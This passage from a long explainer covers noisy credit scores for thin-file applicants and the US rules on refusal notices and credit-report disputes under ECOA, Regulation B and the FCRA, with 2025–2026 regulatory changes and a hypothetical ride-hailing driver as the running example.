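V is the variance of true risk among applicants, expressed in score points, and N is the variance of the noise. When N is small, w is close to 1 and the lender takes the score almost at face value.

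Suppose the average score is 600 and applicants' true scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, so their variance, V, is 1,600. Two applicants both score 640. One has a long credit file, and the noise in that score has a standard deviation of 20 points. The other has a short file, and the noise has a standard deviation of 44 points, which is 2.2 times as large. Blattner and Nelson estimated the same ratio between the noise in minority applicants' scores and the noise in other applicants' scores.

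| | Long file | Short file |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 640 | 640 |
| Variance of the noise (N) | 400 | 1,936 |
| Weight on the score (w) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Lender's estimate | 632 | 618 |

A lender that requires an estimate of at least 620 approves the first applicant and refuses the second. The second applicant may be just as safe but cannot prove it, and a dispute would not help because nothing in the file is false. A lender that compared the raw scores with a cut-off would approve both, but it would wrongly approve and wrongly refuse more people with short files.

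#### Would a better model help?

Noise could come from the scoring model or the data. A model might fit the majority well and everyone else badly, because race can't legally be used in it and minority borrowers make up a small part of the data. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models with up to 219 variables from the credit files of about 365,000 mortgage applicants. They trained separate models for each group, then gave smaller groups more weight. Neither change affected the accuracy gap much, even with advanced machine-learning methods.

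Differences in the files accounted for much more. For people with thin files (one or two accounts), the VantageScore had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14 accounts. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have thin files, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which also makes later defaults harder to predict.

Differences in file length, loan types and past defaults accounted for about half of the gap. Most of the rest was among people with no record of default. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some of these people had defaulted on payday loans, which the big bureaus do not usually record, so they added data from a specialist bureau that covers such loans, but the gap stayed the same. Another possible explanation is that people with unstable incomes are harder to predict, because a credit file doesn't show who is about to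 lose a job.

#### What better data would change

Blattner and Nelson then simulated what would happen if minority applicants' scores became as precise as everyone else's. Minority applicants' approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half the gain would come from lenders no longer refusing people who were good risks.

More precise credit scores would raise approvals for low-income applicants by only 0.8 percentage points. They would help the safe borrowers in this group, but would also identify risky borrowers whom lenders now approve by mistake.

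The simulation behind these results assumes perfect competition among lenders and leaves out differences in interest rates. It also assumes that someone has found data that would make the scores equally precise, and the payday loan test shows that adding records does not always do that. Bank-account data looks more promising for people with thin files, since FinRegLab's study found that it predicted default even among borrowers without a credit score. More data would not remove real differences in risk, such as those caused by discrimination in the job market.

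Thin files can also stay thin. If lenders refuse someone because of a short file, that person can't lengthen it by repaying a loan, so their score may be just as noisy the next time they apply.

### Errors in driving data

The FTC and PERC studied only credit reports, so their error rates do not apply to official driving records, telematics data or platform work records. These three kinds of driving data can be wrong in different ways and must be checked differently.

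Official driving records are the kind of driving record most like a credit file. They can omit a violation, include someone else's, or show a suspension that has already ended. Companies that resell these records have to match them to people, as credit bureaus do. A case from employment screening shows how resold public records can go wrong. In 2012 the FTC charged HireRight Solutions, which sold background reports to employers, with failing to keep criminal records up to date and listing the same offence more than once. The FTC also alleged that in numerous cases its reports included the wrong person's records. HireRight paid a $2.6 million penalty, Mithal told the Senate. The case does not provide an error rate, and there is no reason to assume that driving records are wrong as often.

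Telematics data can be accurate but describe the wrong person. Sensors in a car record how the car moves, whoever is driving. If the ride-hailing driver lends the car to a cousin who brakes hard and speeds, a report in the driver's name may include the cousin's trips. The companies that bought General Motors' data could match each car to a customer, but that does not establish who was driving at a given time. Phone apps have the reverse problem, because the phone usually stays with its owner, who may be a passenger in someone else's car or on a bus.

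An accurate record can also mislead. If a driver loses points for braking hard to avoid a child, the driving score is calculated correctly, but the deduction is noise, like that in a credit score based on a thin file. Platform work records can also be correct but incomplete when a driver works for two companies.

The FTC's method would work fairly well for official driving records, because people generally know whether they got a speeding ticket. It would work badly for telematics, because hardly anyone can remember whether they braked hard at a particular moment months ago, and some of the reports based on General Motors' data listed hundreds of such events. To measure the error rate in telematics data, researchers would need an independent record of each trip, such as a second sensor to check the measurements and a log or camera to show who was driving.

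## What must a US lender tell a refused applicant?

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, a US lender that refuses the ride-hailing driver must give the main reasons or tell the driver how to ask for them. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires the lender to disclose any score it used, name the credit bureau, and explain the driver's rights to get a free report and dispute its contents. Neither law requires the lender to identify the record behind a low score, so the driver has to find the false late payment in the credit report.

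### Two federal duties

The next table compares Regulation B's requirements, from the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, with those of section 615(a) of the FCRA (§ 1681m(a) in the U.S. Code). The law calls a report from any consumer reporting agency a "consumer report", so the term includes credit reports and the driving reports that Verisk and LexisNexis sold.

| | ECOA and Regulation B | FCRA, section 615(a) |
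|---|---|---|
| Who must give notice | The lender | Anyone who takes adverse action because of a consumer report, including landlords, insurers and employers |
| When the duty applies | Whatever data the lender used | When a consumer report contributed to the decision |
| Deadline | 30 days after the lender receives a complete application | None in the section itself |
| Explanation | The main reasons for the decision, or notice of the right to ask for them | Any score used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of inquiries |
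| Outside source | No need to name it | The agency's name, address and telephone number, and a statement that it did not make the decision and cannot explain it |
| Rights | Protection from discrimination, with the name of the federal agency responsible | A free report within 60 days, and a dispute |

A lender can meet both duties in one letter, and the CFPB's sample forms are designed for that. Regulation B normally requires a written notice, but a lender that received 150 or fewer applications in the previous calendar year may give it orally. When two people apply together, the lender has to notify only one of them.

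Adverse action also includes closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing a higher credit limit. The lender again has 30 days to send the notice when it changes an existing account. If it responds to an application with a different offer, such as a smaller loan, and the applicant does not accept, it has 90 days from the offer to send the notice.

A lender can send a refusal notice that leaves out the reasons and tells applicants they can ask for them. The lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send the notice, the applicant then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has another 30 days to answer. If both sides use all their time, the reasons arrive 120 days after the complete application. The right to a free report expires 60 days after the notice, so it's safer for the applicant to order the report as soon as the notice arrives.

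A driver who applies through a car dealership can also be refused without explanation. If the dealer sends the application to three lenders, two refuse, and the driver accepts a loan from the third, the two that refused do not have to send a Regulation B notice. If the driver takes no loan, each lender that refused must give notice, though the dealer may send one letter for all of them. Under the official staff commentary on Regulation B, a dealer who only passes on applications has no duty to give notice. But a federal appeals court held in *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004) that a dealer who decides not to send an application to any lender has in effect refused credit.

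### What counts as a specific reason

Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific, main reasons for a refusal. The lender can't simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant fell short of its passing score. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a main factor, even one whose connection to repayment is unclear. The official comments give "age of automobile" as an example of such a factor.

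The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The regulation does not require a specific number of reasons, but the CFPB considers listing more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

The reasons a lender must give also depend on how it made the decision. If software refused the application because of its score, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the application passed that stage but a loan officer refused it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score fell in a middle band and an officer made the final decision, the reasons must come from both the score's factors and the officer's review. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

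These rules are hard to apply to a score bought from another company. A lender that compares such a score with a cut-off has considered only one number, so it could argue that "credit score too low" accurately describes its decision. The regulation's wording partly supports this argument, because it refers to a score on "the creditor's credit scoring system" and to factors the creditor considered.

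According to the CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that refuses someone because their credit history shows overdue debts must give those debts as the reason. Listing the key factors behind the credit score, as the FCRA requires, does not satisfy this duty, so the lender has to work out which of those factors led to its own decision.

The law's purpose also supports giving the underlying reason. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) cites a 1976 Senate report, according to which the reasons would help applicants correct mistakes when a lender had acted on wrong information.

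Regulation B also limits which applicants a lender can use for comparison when it selects the reasons for refusal. Comparing the driver with applicants who passed despite a late payment left the late payment out of the reasons. A lender would struggle to show that this method gives results "substantially similar" to those of the methods the comments approve.

### The notice the driver would receive

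A lender that follows both laws could send the driver the letter below. The details, including the score's scale, are invented. Square brackets mark standard text and contact details.

For example, a lender that refuses an $18,000 loan for a used car might send a notice with its name and address, giving late payments on credit accounts as the main reason. The lender includes a standard paragraph on the ban on discrimination in lending, with the name and address of the federal agency responsible for that lender. It explains that it based the decision partly on a credit report, and gives the bureau's name, address and toll-free number. It adds that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. It tells the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report from the bureau if they ask within 60 days, and that they have the right to dispute anything inaccurate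 or incomplete with the bureau. It also gives the applicant's credit score, 595 on a scale from 480 to 680, with the date of the score and the name of the company that provided it. Finally, it lists the key factors that lowered the score, which were late payments, card balances and the age of the oldest account.

| Part of the letter | What the driver learns | What the driver still doesn't know |
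|---|---|---|
| Main reason | Late payments led to the refusal | Which account and month, and whether there was more than one late payment |
| Score | The number the lender used, and its scale | The cut-off of 620, and the 45 points lost to the late payment |
| Key factors | What kept the score below the maximum | That the driver would have passed despite the card balances and the age of the oldest account |
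| Credit bureau | Where to get the report and dispute it | Which company supplied the false record, and whether other bureaus have it too |

An attentive driver who has never paid late would know from this letter that "late payments" must be wrong, and could find the account in the free report. But a driver who once paid a bill late might assume the lender meant that bill and never check.

A letter that only mentions the right to ask for reasons would be less useful because it would omit the main reason. It would still list the score's three key factors, but the driver could take them all as reasons for the refusal. The driver might then think that paying down the cards is as urgent as checking for a false record.

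### Data direct from a ride-hailing company

Now suppose the lender got the driver's trips, earnings and passenger ratings directly from a ride-hailing company and refused the loan because of them. Section 615(a) would apply only if the data came from a consumer reporting agency. Under the FCRA, a company generally does not become a consumer reporting agency by passing on records of its own dealings with a person.

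Section 615(b)(1) applies when information from someone other than a consumer reporting agency leads a lender to refuse credit or charge more for it. The information can concern a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. That description is broad enough to include earnings and ratings, so the section would probably cover a ride-hailing company's data, although it does not mention such companies.

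The lender would then have to tell the driver, along with the refusal, that they can request the reasons in writing. If the driver does so within 60 days, the lender must disclose the "nature of the information" within a reasonable time. The answer might be "your earnings record from a ride-hailing company". The section doesn't expressly require the lender to name the company or show the driver the figures. It also doesn't give the driver a free copy of the figures or a right to dispute them.

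Section 615(b)(1) covers only credit for personal, family or household purposes, which leaves another gap, particularly for drivers. A driver who buys a car mainly to carry passengers may be taking out a business loan. Regulation B classifies loans by their primary purpose. If the same test applied to section 615(b)(1), the drivers whose work records matter most to a lender could lose this protection.

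The driver's rights also depend on the route the data takes:

- If the driver downloads the earnings record and gives it to the lender, the lender may not have to send an FCRA notice at all. The official comments describe the FCRA's duty as covering information from sources other than the applicant and the lender's own files.
- If the ride-hailing company makes the loan itself, the record is in the lender's own files, so the same reasoning applies.
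- If the lender and the ride-hailing company belong to the same corporate group, section 615(b)(2) sets a 30-day limit for answering a request. But it excludes records of a company's own transactions and experiences with the person, which probably include trips and earnings.
- If a consumer reporting agency collects the record and sells it to the lender, section 615(a) applies in full, with the agency's name, a free report and the right to dispute.

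Two drivers could therefore be refused a loan because of the same earnings record, but only one would have the right to get a free copy of it and dispute it.

Regulation B fills part of this gap, because it applies whatever the source of the data. If a passenger rating of 4.6 was a main reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose the rating as a factor. Regulation B also covers business loans, under somewhat looser rules. If a business has revenue of up to $1 million, the lender may tell the applicant of the refusal orally, and may explain the right to request reasons at the time of application. Larger businesses get written reasons only if they request them in writing within 60 days.

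### Approved on worse terms

A false record can also lead to a more expensive loan. Suppose the lender approves the driver for $20,000 over five years, but at 12% interest instead of the 8% it would charge at a score of 640. The monthly payment rises from about $406 to $445, so the driver pays about $2,360 more over the life of the loan.

If the driver had asked for 8% and turned down the offer of 12%, Regulation B would treat this as a refusal and require the lender to give reasons. If the driver accepts 12%, there is no adverse action under Regulation B, and the lender does not have to explain its decision.

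Section 615(h) of the FCRA provides a weaker protection, the risk-based pricing notice. A lender must send one if a consumer report leads it to give someone materially worse terms than the best terms it offers to a substantial share of its customers. The U.S. Code leaves the definition of "materially" to the CFPB.

The notice must tell the borrower that a consumer report affected the terms. It must also name the agency, explain how to get a free report, and give the score with the key factors that lowered it. It does not have to state what rate the borrower would have got with a better score, so the driver would not learn that the late payment cost $2,360.

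Some borrowers on poor terms get no such notice. The lender can skip it if the borrower applied for specific terms and received them, unless the lender set those terms after seeing the borrower's credit report. For example, a lender that advertises car loans at 12% need not send the notice to a driver who applies for that rate and gets it. The CFPB's rules also allow lenders to give all applicants a general notice with their credit score instead, so that they don't have to work out whose terms are worse. Because every applicant gets the general notice, it gives a borrower less reason to think that something in their report raised the price.

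### Do the duties change when an algorithm decides?

The CFPB answered this question in two circulars, which were policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, it concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons whatever technology they use. A lender could not defend itself by saying that its model was too complex to understand. If it used a separate tool to explain the model, such as SHAP or LIME, it had to be able to check that the explanations were accurate, which the CFPB warned might not be possible for some models.

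The second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the wording of the reasons. Lenders often choose them from a checklist in the CFPB's sample forms. The CFPB rejected ticking the closest item when it did not describe the actual reason. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, it would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop or the goods.

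The same reasoning would apply to platform work records. A lender that refused a driver because of low passenger ratings could not give "insufficient income" as the reason, even if it used the ratings to predict income.

The law firm Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) argued that the CFPB was asking for more detail in its second circular than in its own sample forms, which list reasons such as an unsatisfactory payment history without referring to any particular transaction. The objection is fair for ordinary credit data, so a letter that mentions only "late payments" is probably lawful. It is weaker for unusual data, because a familiar phrase from the checklist can hide that the lender used such data.

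#### The withdrawal of the circulars

On 12 May, the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, in the Federal Register (2025). It said it did so because it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, was cutting back its enforcement, and did not think anyone's reliance on the guidance justified keeping it. It also argued that much of its past guidance had gone beyond the law, but did not identify these two circulars as examples. The CFPB left open the possibility of reinstating some of the documents after a review.

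Lenders must still give specific reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The circulars stated that they created no legal requirements, and the first relied mainly on provisions that are still in force, including the ban on citing a failure to reach a passing score and the requirement to describe the factors actually used. The official comments on Regulation B also remain, and they carry more weight than the circulars did because ECOA protects lenders who follow them in good faith from civil liability.

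The withdrawal removed some guidance for lenders on how the CFPB would apply these rules to new kinds of data, along with a clear statement that applicants could quote. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), which advises consumers' lawyers, argues that those lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. A judge does not have to follow the documents but may find their reasoning convincing.

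#### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes. The CFPB removed the provisions on disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed the rule.

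None of these changes concerns notices. The CFPB's July 2026 examiner manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, repeats the 30-day deadline and the duty to give specific reasons. The updated official comments also keep the earlier text on how lenders should choose and describe those reasons.

Lenders were due to give the CFPB data on applications from small businesses, including their reasons for refusing them. A separate rule from May 2026 drops the reasons from these reports, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Business applicants keep their right to an explanation, but regulators and researchers will not be able to use the reports to study why lenders refuse small businesses.

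### How good are the notices in practice?

In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeals court found a car lender's refusal notice too vague to meet the legal standard. The lender had told the applicant that his credit references were insufficient. Lenders can still be tempted to pick a broad phrase like this from a list.

In 2008, the FTC accused CompuCredit, a credit card company, of reducing customers' credit limits because of where they shopped. According to the CFPB, the merchants included pawn shops and night clubs. The complaint shows why a customer might need a more specific reason than "purchasing history", but it contains only allegations about one company.

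Such cases cannot show how many notices are inaccurate, because people rarely sue over an explanation they have no reason to doubt. To measure that, an auditor would need a random sample of notices and the models and records behind them. The FinRegLab and Stanford tests came closest, but the researchers did not see the notices real lenders sent. The disagreements they found between explanation tools are still some cause for concern.

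Enforcement may not fill this gap soon. The CFPB plans to limit its enforcement to what the law strictly requires. State attorneys general, bank regulators and the FTC share some of its powers, and applicants can sue under ECOA themselves, as in *Fischl*. But to sue, the driver would need some evidence that the stated reason was wrong.

### What Colorado and California add

Two state laws on automated decisions are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's goes further for loan applicants.

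Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It applies when software that processes personal data "materially influences" an important decision about someone. These decisions include lending, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026).

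*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (Mondaq, 2026) adds that people can ask for a meaningful human review after an unfavourable decision. Federal law does not require lenders to offer such a review.

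Colorado also gives more protection to people who get a loan on poor terms. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) explains that an "adverse outcome" includes a materially worse price. A driver who accepted a loan at 12% could be entitled to an explanation of the decision, as well as the credit score and its key factors.

How much this helps with an outside score will depend on what counts as data used by the AI. If that includes the credit report behind the score, the driver would see the false late payment without ordering the report. If it includes only what the lender's own software received, the driver might see just the score, 595. Colorado's attorney general has to issue rules on what lenders must disclose after an adverse outcome, and these could settle the question.

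The attorney general published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. The draft kept the January start date, but the attorney general promised to focus enforcement at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise was not binding. The Chamber wants the rules to apply no earlier than 12 months after their final publication.

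The law could still take effect late. Skadden notes that the start date depends on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

Applicants can't sue lenders under this law. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that only the attorney general can enforce it. If a lender can fix a violation, it normally gets 60 days to do so before the attorney general acts, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

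Rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act cover lending decisions in which software fully or largely replaces human judgment. Companies must notify people before using such software, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in some cases let them opt out.

Most loan applicants will probably get little from these rules. Zweifel-Keegan points out that they bind only businesses covered by the privacy law, which excludes many smaller ones. The privacy law also exempts personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (the federal law on financial privacy) and much of the use of credit reports that the FCRA already regulates. The rules would therefore largely not apply to a typical car loan decision based on an application form and a credit report.

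## How does a US applicant dispute the data?

A US applicant who finds a false record can dispute it for free with the credit bureau, the furnisher, or both. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything wrong or anything it cannot verify. But the lender that relied on the false record does not have to reconsider its decision, so the ride-hailing driver has to get the false late payment removed and then apply for the loan again.

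The dispute procedure is for false or incomplete records. It gives little help to an applicant whose file is accurate but whose score the bureau miscalculated, and no help to one who thinks a correctly calculated score is unfair.

### Getting the file

The refusal notice gives the driver the bureau's name and a score of 595. Section 609 of the FCRA requires a consumer reporting agency to give people all the information in their file if they ask and prove who they are. The agency must also name the sources of the information and list everyone who obtained a report in the past year, or in the past two years if it was for employment. These disclosures show the driver which account has a late payment, in which month, and that the card issuer reported it.

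The report is free after a refusal, and the three big bureaus also offer everyone a free weekly report through a joint website. Ordering all three reports makes sense because the notice names only the bureau the lender used, and the card issuer may have sent the same false record to the others.

### Disputing the late payment

Section 611 covers disputes with the bureau. The driver identifies the account and the month, states that the payment arrived on time, and attaches a bank statement that proves it. The bureau can dismiss a dispute as frivolous if it contains too little information. It must then notify the applicant of the dismissal within five business days and explain what is missing.

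If the bureau accepts the dispute, it must notify the card issuer within five business days of receiving the dispute and pass on all the relevant information the driver sent. It usually does this through an electronic message called an automated consumer dispute verification (ACDV). The message reduces the dispute to a code, such as one for a disputed payment history, and can include a short comment and copies of documents. The furnisher checks its records and either confirms the item or tells the bureau to change or delete it. The CFPB's 2012 industry survey found that the big bureaus passed about 85% of disputed items to furnishers and settled the rest themselves.

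This system can miss errors because the furnisher may only compare two copies of the same mistake. If the card issuer's computer wrongly shows a late payment in March and the bureau's file does too, the issuer "verifies" the item. The driver's bank statement could reveal the mistake, but only if the bureau forwards it and someone at the card issuer reads it.

Courts have held that both the bureau and the furnisher must sometimes investigate further. In *Johnson v. MBNA America Bank* (2004), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a card issuer whose staff had checked a dispute only against the company's computer records. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), another appeals court held that a bureau may have to look beyond the furnisher's answer, depending on what the consumer has told it and what a further check would cost. Some courts have also held that a bureau does not have to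 settle legal questions, such as whether a contract binds someone. The driver is in a stronger position because a payment date is a question of fact.

The driver can also write directly to the card issuer under section 623. The issuer has the same time to investigate as a bureau would, and it must correct any mistake it finds with every bureau that received the false record. But the driver can sue the issuer over a poor investigation only if a bureau has notified the issuer of the dispute, so it is safer to write to both the bureau and the issuer.

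### The timeline

Suppose the refusal notice arrives on day 1 and the bureau receives the dispute on day 3.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The driver receives the refusal notice and downloads the free report |
| 3 | The bureau receives the dispute and the bank statement |
| About 10 | Deadline for the bureau to notify the card issuer |
| About 33 | Normal deadline for the bureau to finish its investigation |
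| About 40 | Deadline for the bureau to send the results, if it used the full 30 days |
| About 48 | Deadline for the investigation if the bureau gets a 15-day extension |

The bureau gets the extension only if the driver sends further relevant information during the first 30 days and the bureau has not already found the item to be wrong or impossible to verify. It also has 45 days if the dispute follows the free annual report that the law guarantees everyone. A driver can avoid both delays by sending all the evidence at the start and using the free report that comes with the refusal.

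The bureau must include a new copy of the report with the results if the file has changed. On request, it must also describe how it investigated and identify the furnisher it contacted. If the bureau deleted the late payment, it can restore the entry only if the card issuer certifies that the record is complete and accurate. It must then tell the driver within five business days.

If the bureau refuses to change the record, the driver can add a statement to the file. The bureau can limit the statement to 100 words if it helps the driver write a clear summary. Later reports must include the statement or a summary of it, but scoring models use the coded records, not the text. A loan officer might read the statement and ask for the bank record, but software that compares a score with a cut-off will still use 595.

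### Why the lender does not have to reopen the application

Even if the bureau deletes the late payment and the driver's score returns to 640, the lender's refusal still stands. The FCRA requires the bureau to correct the file but does not require the lender to reconsider its decision.

The driver can ask the bureau to notify the lender of the deletion. Section 611 requires the bureau to notify any company the driver names that received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if the report was for employment. The lender may then reconsider, but if it doesn't, the driver has to apply again. The new application may add a hard inquiry, which would lower the score by a few points, but a score of 640 would still be above the cut-off of 620. By then, the dealer may have sold the car, or the lender may have raised its cut-off.

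The correction does not change an existing loan either. If the driver had accepted the offer of 12% interest instead of 8%, the rate would stay at 12% unless the driver refinanced with another lender at a better rate.

### Rapid rescoring in mortgages

Mortgage applicants may have a faster option called rapid rescoring. The lender sends proof of a change to the bureau, usually through the company that supplies its credit reports. The bureau updates the file, typically within a few business days, and the lender orders a new score. Applicants cannot buy this service directly from the bureaus.

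Rapid rescoring requires proof before it can begin. A letter from the card issuer admitting that it reported the late payment by mistake would normally be enough, but the applicant's word alone would not. Rapid rescoring therefore speeds up a correction that the furnisher has already accepted, and it doesn't replace a dispute. Lenders also use it to reflect real changes, such as a card balance that the applicant has just paid off.

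Under the middle-score rule for US mortgages, the lender may need to update more than one file to raise the score used for the driver's mortgage. If the false late payment is at all three bureaus, the driver might have a score of 595 at each. Correcting one file raises that bureau's score to 640, but the middle score is still 595. Correcting a second file raises the middle score to 640, which would reduce the fee on the $300,000 mortgage described earlier from $8,250 to $6,750. Correcting the third file is still worthwhile, because another lender may use only that one.

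### Going to court

An applicant can sue a bureau or furnisher for failing to conduct a reasonable investigation. A false record is not enough to win, because a bureau that took reasonable care and still got it wrong has not broken this part of the law. An applicant also cannot sue a furnisher, such as a card issuer, just for reporting a false late payment, since only regulators and state officials can enforce the duty to report accurately.

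If the bureau or furnisher was negligent, the applicant can recover actual losses and legal fees. For a wilful violation, a court can award between $100 and $1,000 even without proof of the amount lost, and can add punitive damages. The applicant must sue within two years of discovering the violation and within five years of the violation itself.

Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes an Illinois lawsuit over a credit report. A woman said her report showed a growing card balance and listed the debt as written off, even though the issuer had credited the late fees and interest back to her. She accused the three credit bureaus of failing to investigate properly. The judge refused to dismiss the case, which means only that her claims were strong enough to continue. Credit reporting cases helped push federal consumer protection lawsuits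 to a ten-year high in 2025, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*.

A lawsuit may be the only practical remedy when a credit file is accurate but the score calculated from it is wrong. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over scores it miscalculated in 2022, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*.

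### Seeing and correcting driving data

The FCRA covers driving data when a company regularly collects it to sell reports that others use to decide on credit, insurance or employment. The Act can therefore cover a speeding record or braking event held by one company but not the same data held by another.

| Data and holder | Where to ask for a correction | Do sections 609 and 611 apply? |
|---|---|---|
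| Official driving record at a licensing authority | The authority, or the court that reported the offence | The correction procedure comes from state law |
| Copy of that record at a reporting company | The licensing authority first, then the company | Yes, if the company sells it for such decisions |
| Telematics data at LexisNexis or Verisk | LexisNexis or Verisk | Yes, if the company sells it for such decisions |
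| Telematics data at a carmaker | The carmaker | Generally not |
| Platform work record at a ride-hailing company | The ride-hailing company | Generally not |

To dispute an official driving record, the driver first orders a copy from the state's licensing authority. If it shows a speeding conviction that a court has dismissed, the driver gets proof from the court and asks the authority to update the record. It is best to do this before disputing the record with a company that resells it, because a reseller that checks its file against an uncorrected official record will find that they match. After the official record is corrected, the driver should also request the reseller's file, which may still contain the old version.

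To check telematics data, a driver can request their file from LexisNexis Risk Solutions or Verisk, the two companies that bought General Motors' data. Section 609 entitles the driver to the events in the file, such as hard braking, and the name of the company that supplied them, but not to a driving score or other risk score. The file may contain no driving data, because General Motors ended both contracts in 2024.

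A telematics event is much harder to dispute than a late payment. Suppose the file shows hard braking at 11pm on a Saturday, when the applicant's cousin had the car. The carmaker can confirm that the car sent this data, but its log may not show who was driving. The applicant has a better chance arguing that the report attributes someone else's driving to them, and attaching evidence such as a plane ticket for that night. If the applicant was driving but braked to avoid a child, the record is accurate, and the best remaining option is to add a statement to the file.

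When the carmaker or ride-hailing company holds the data, the driver usually has to rely on that company's procedures or on a state privacy law. California's law, for example, lets people see and correct their personal information. Drivers of General Motors cars can also use their rights under the company's settlement with the FTC. These remedies don't remove copies the company has already sold, so the driver may have to make a separate request to each company that holds one.

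### How carefully do the bureaus investigate?

The January 2025 order on Equifax's miscalculated scores also covered its handling of disputes. Equifax agreed to pay $15 million. According to ProPublica (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, the company also agreed to improve its online dispute form, stop relying on faulty information from creditors, and stop automatically dismissing repeated disputes from the same person. Equifax had about a year to make many of the changes and must comply for five years after that.

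TransUnion's staffing shows why careful investigations are unlikely to be the norm. ProPublica reports that in 2021 the company had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items, or about 222,000 items per worker. If each person worked 2,000 hours that year, they had an average of 32 seconds per item. This does not measure the time spent on a particular case, because software handles some of the work and one dispute can cover many items. TransUnion says it has since added staff but would not say how many.

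ProPublica also found that in July 2024 the CFPB had approved an action against TransUnion similar to the Equifax case. The CFPB never brought it, and settlement talks ended after the change of administration in January 2025.

#### The case against Experian

The CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025. It accused the company of failing to investigate disputes properly and of letting removed errors reappear on reports, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Accuses Experian Of 'Sham' Consumer Dispute Investigations* (2025). Experian denies the allegations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

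The CFPB's lawsuit against Experian has continued despite the change of leadership at the agency. In March 2025, the judge refused the CFPB's request to pause the case while its new acting director reviewed it, Law360 reported. In May, the court allowed the FCRA claims to proceed, including the claim that Experian sent furnishers incomplete records of disputes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Experian Must Face Biden-Era Suit Over Consumer Data Disputes* (2025).

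The court dismissed two related claims, which the CFPB had brought under a separate law on unfair practices. One accused Experian of only sending an ACDV and adopting the furnisher's answer, while ignoring other relevant information. The court dismissed the claims because the CFPB had not adequately alleged substantial injury, which that law requires (Orrick, 2025), so the ruling did not approve the practice.

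The CFPB later had to rewrite its complaint, and in October 2025 the court refused Experian's request to dismiss parts of the new version. Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the court rejected Experian's defence that the CFPB had waited too long to sue, but left its other defences in place. The allegations remain unproven. According to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions Inc*, the January ruling is the latest step and the two sides are still exchanging evidence.

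#### One failed dispute

Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose case ProPublica reported, went through almost every step of the procedure. Her credit score fell about 85 points because her credit reports showed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her former husband. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified it, without addressing her documents.

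In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed the dispute had not come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026. TransUnion would not discuss her case, but told ProPublica that it cannot change furnished information without sufficient documents and clear instructions. Her case shows that a furnisher's formal confirmation can outweigh a letter from the furnisher's own staff, but because reporters choose striking cases, it can't show how often disputes fail.

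### What the complaints show

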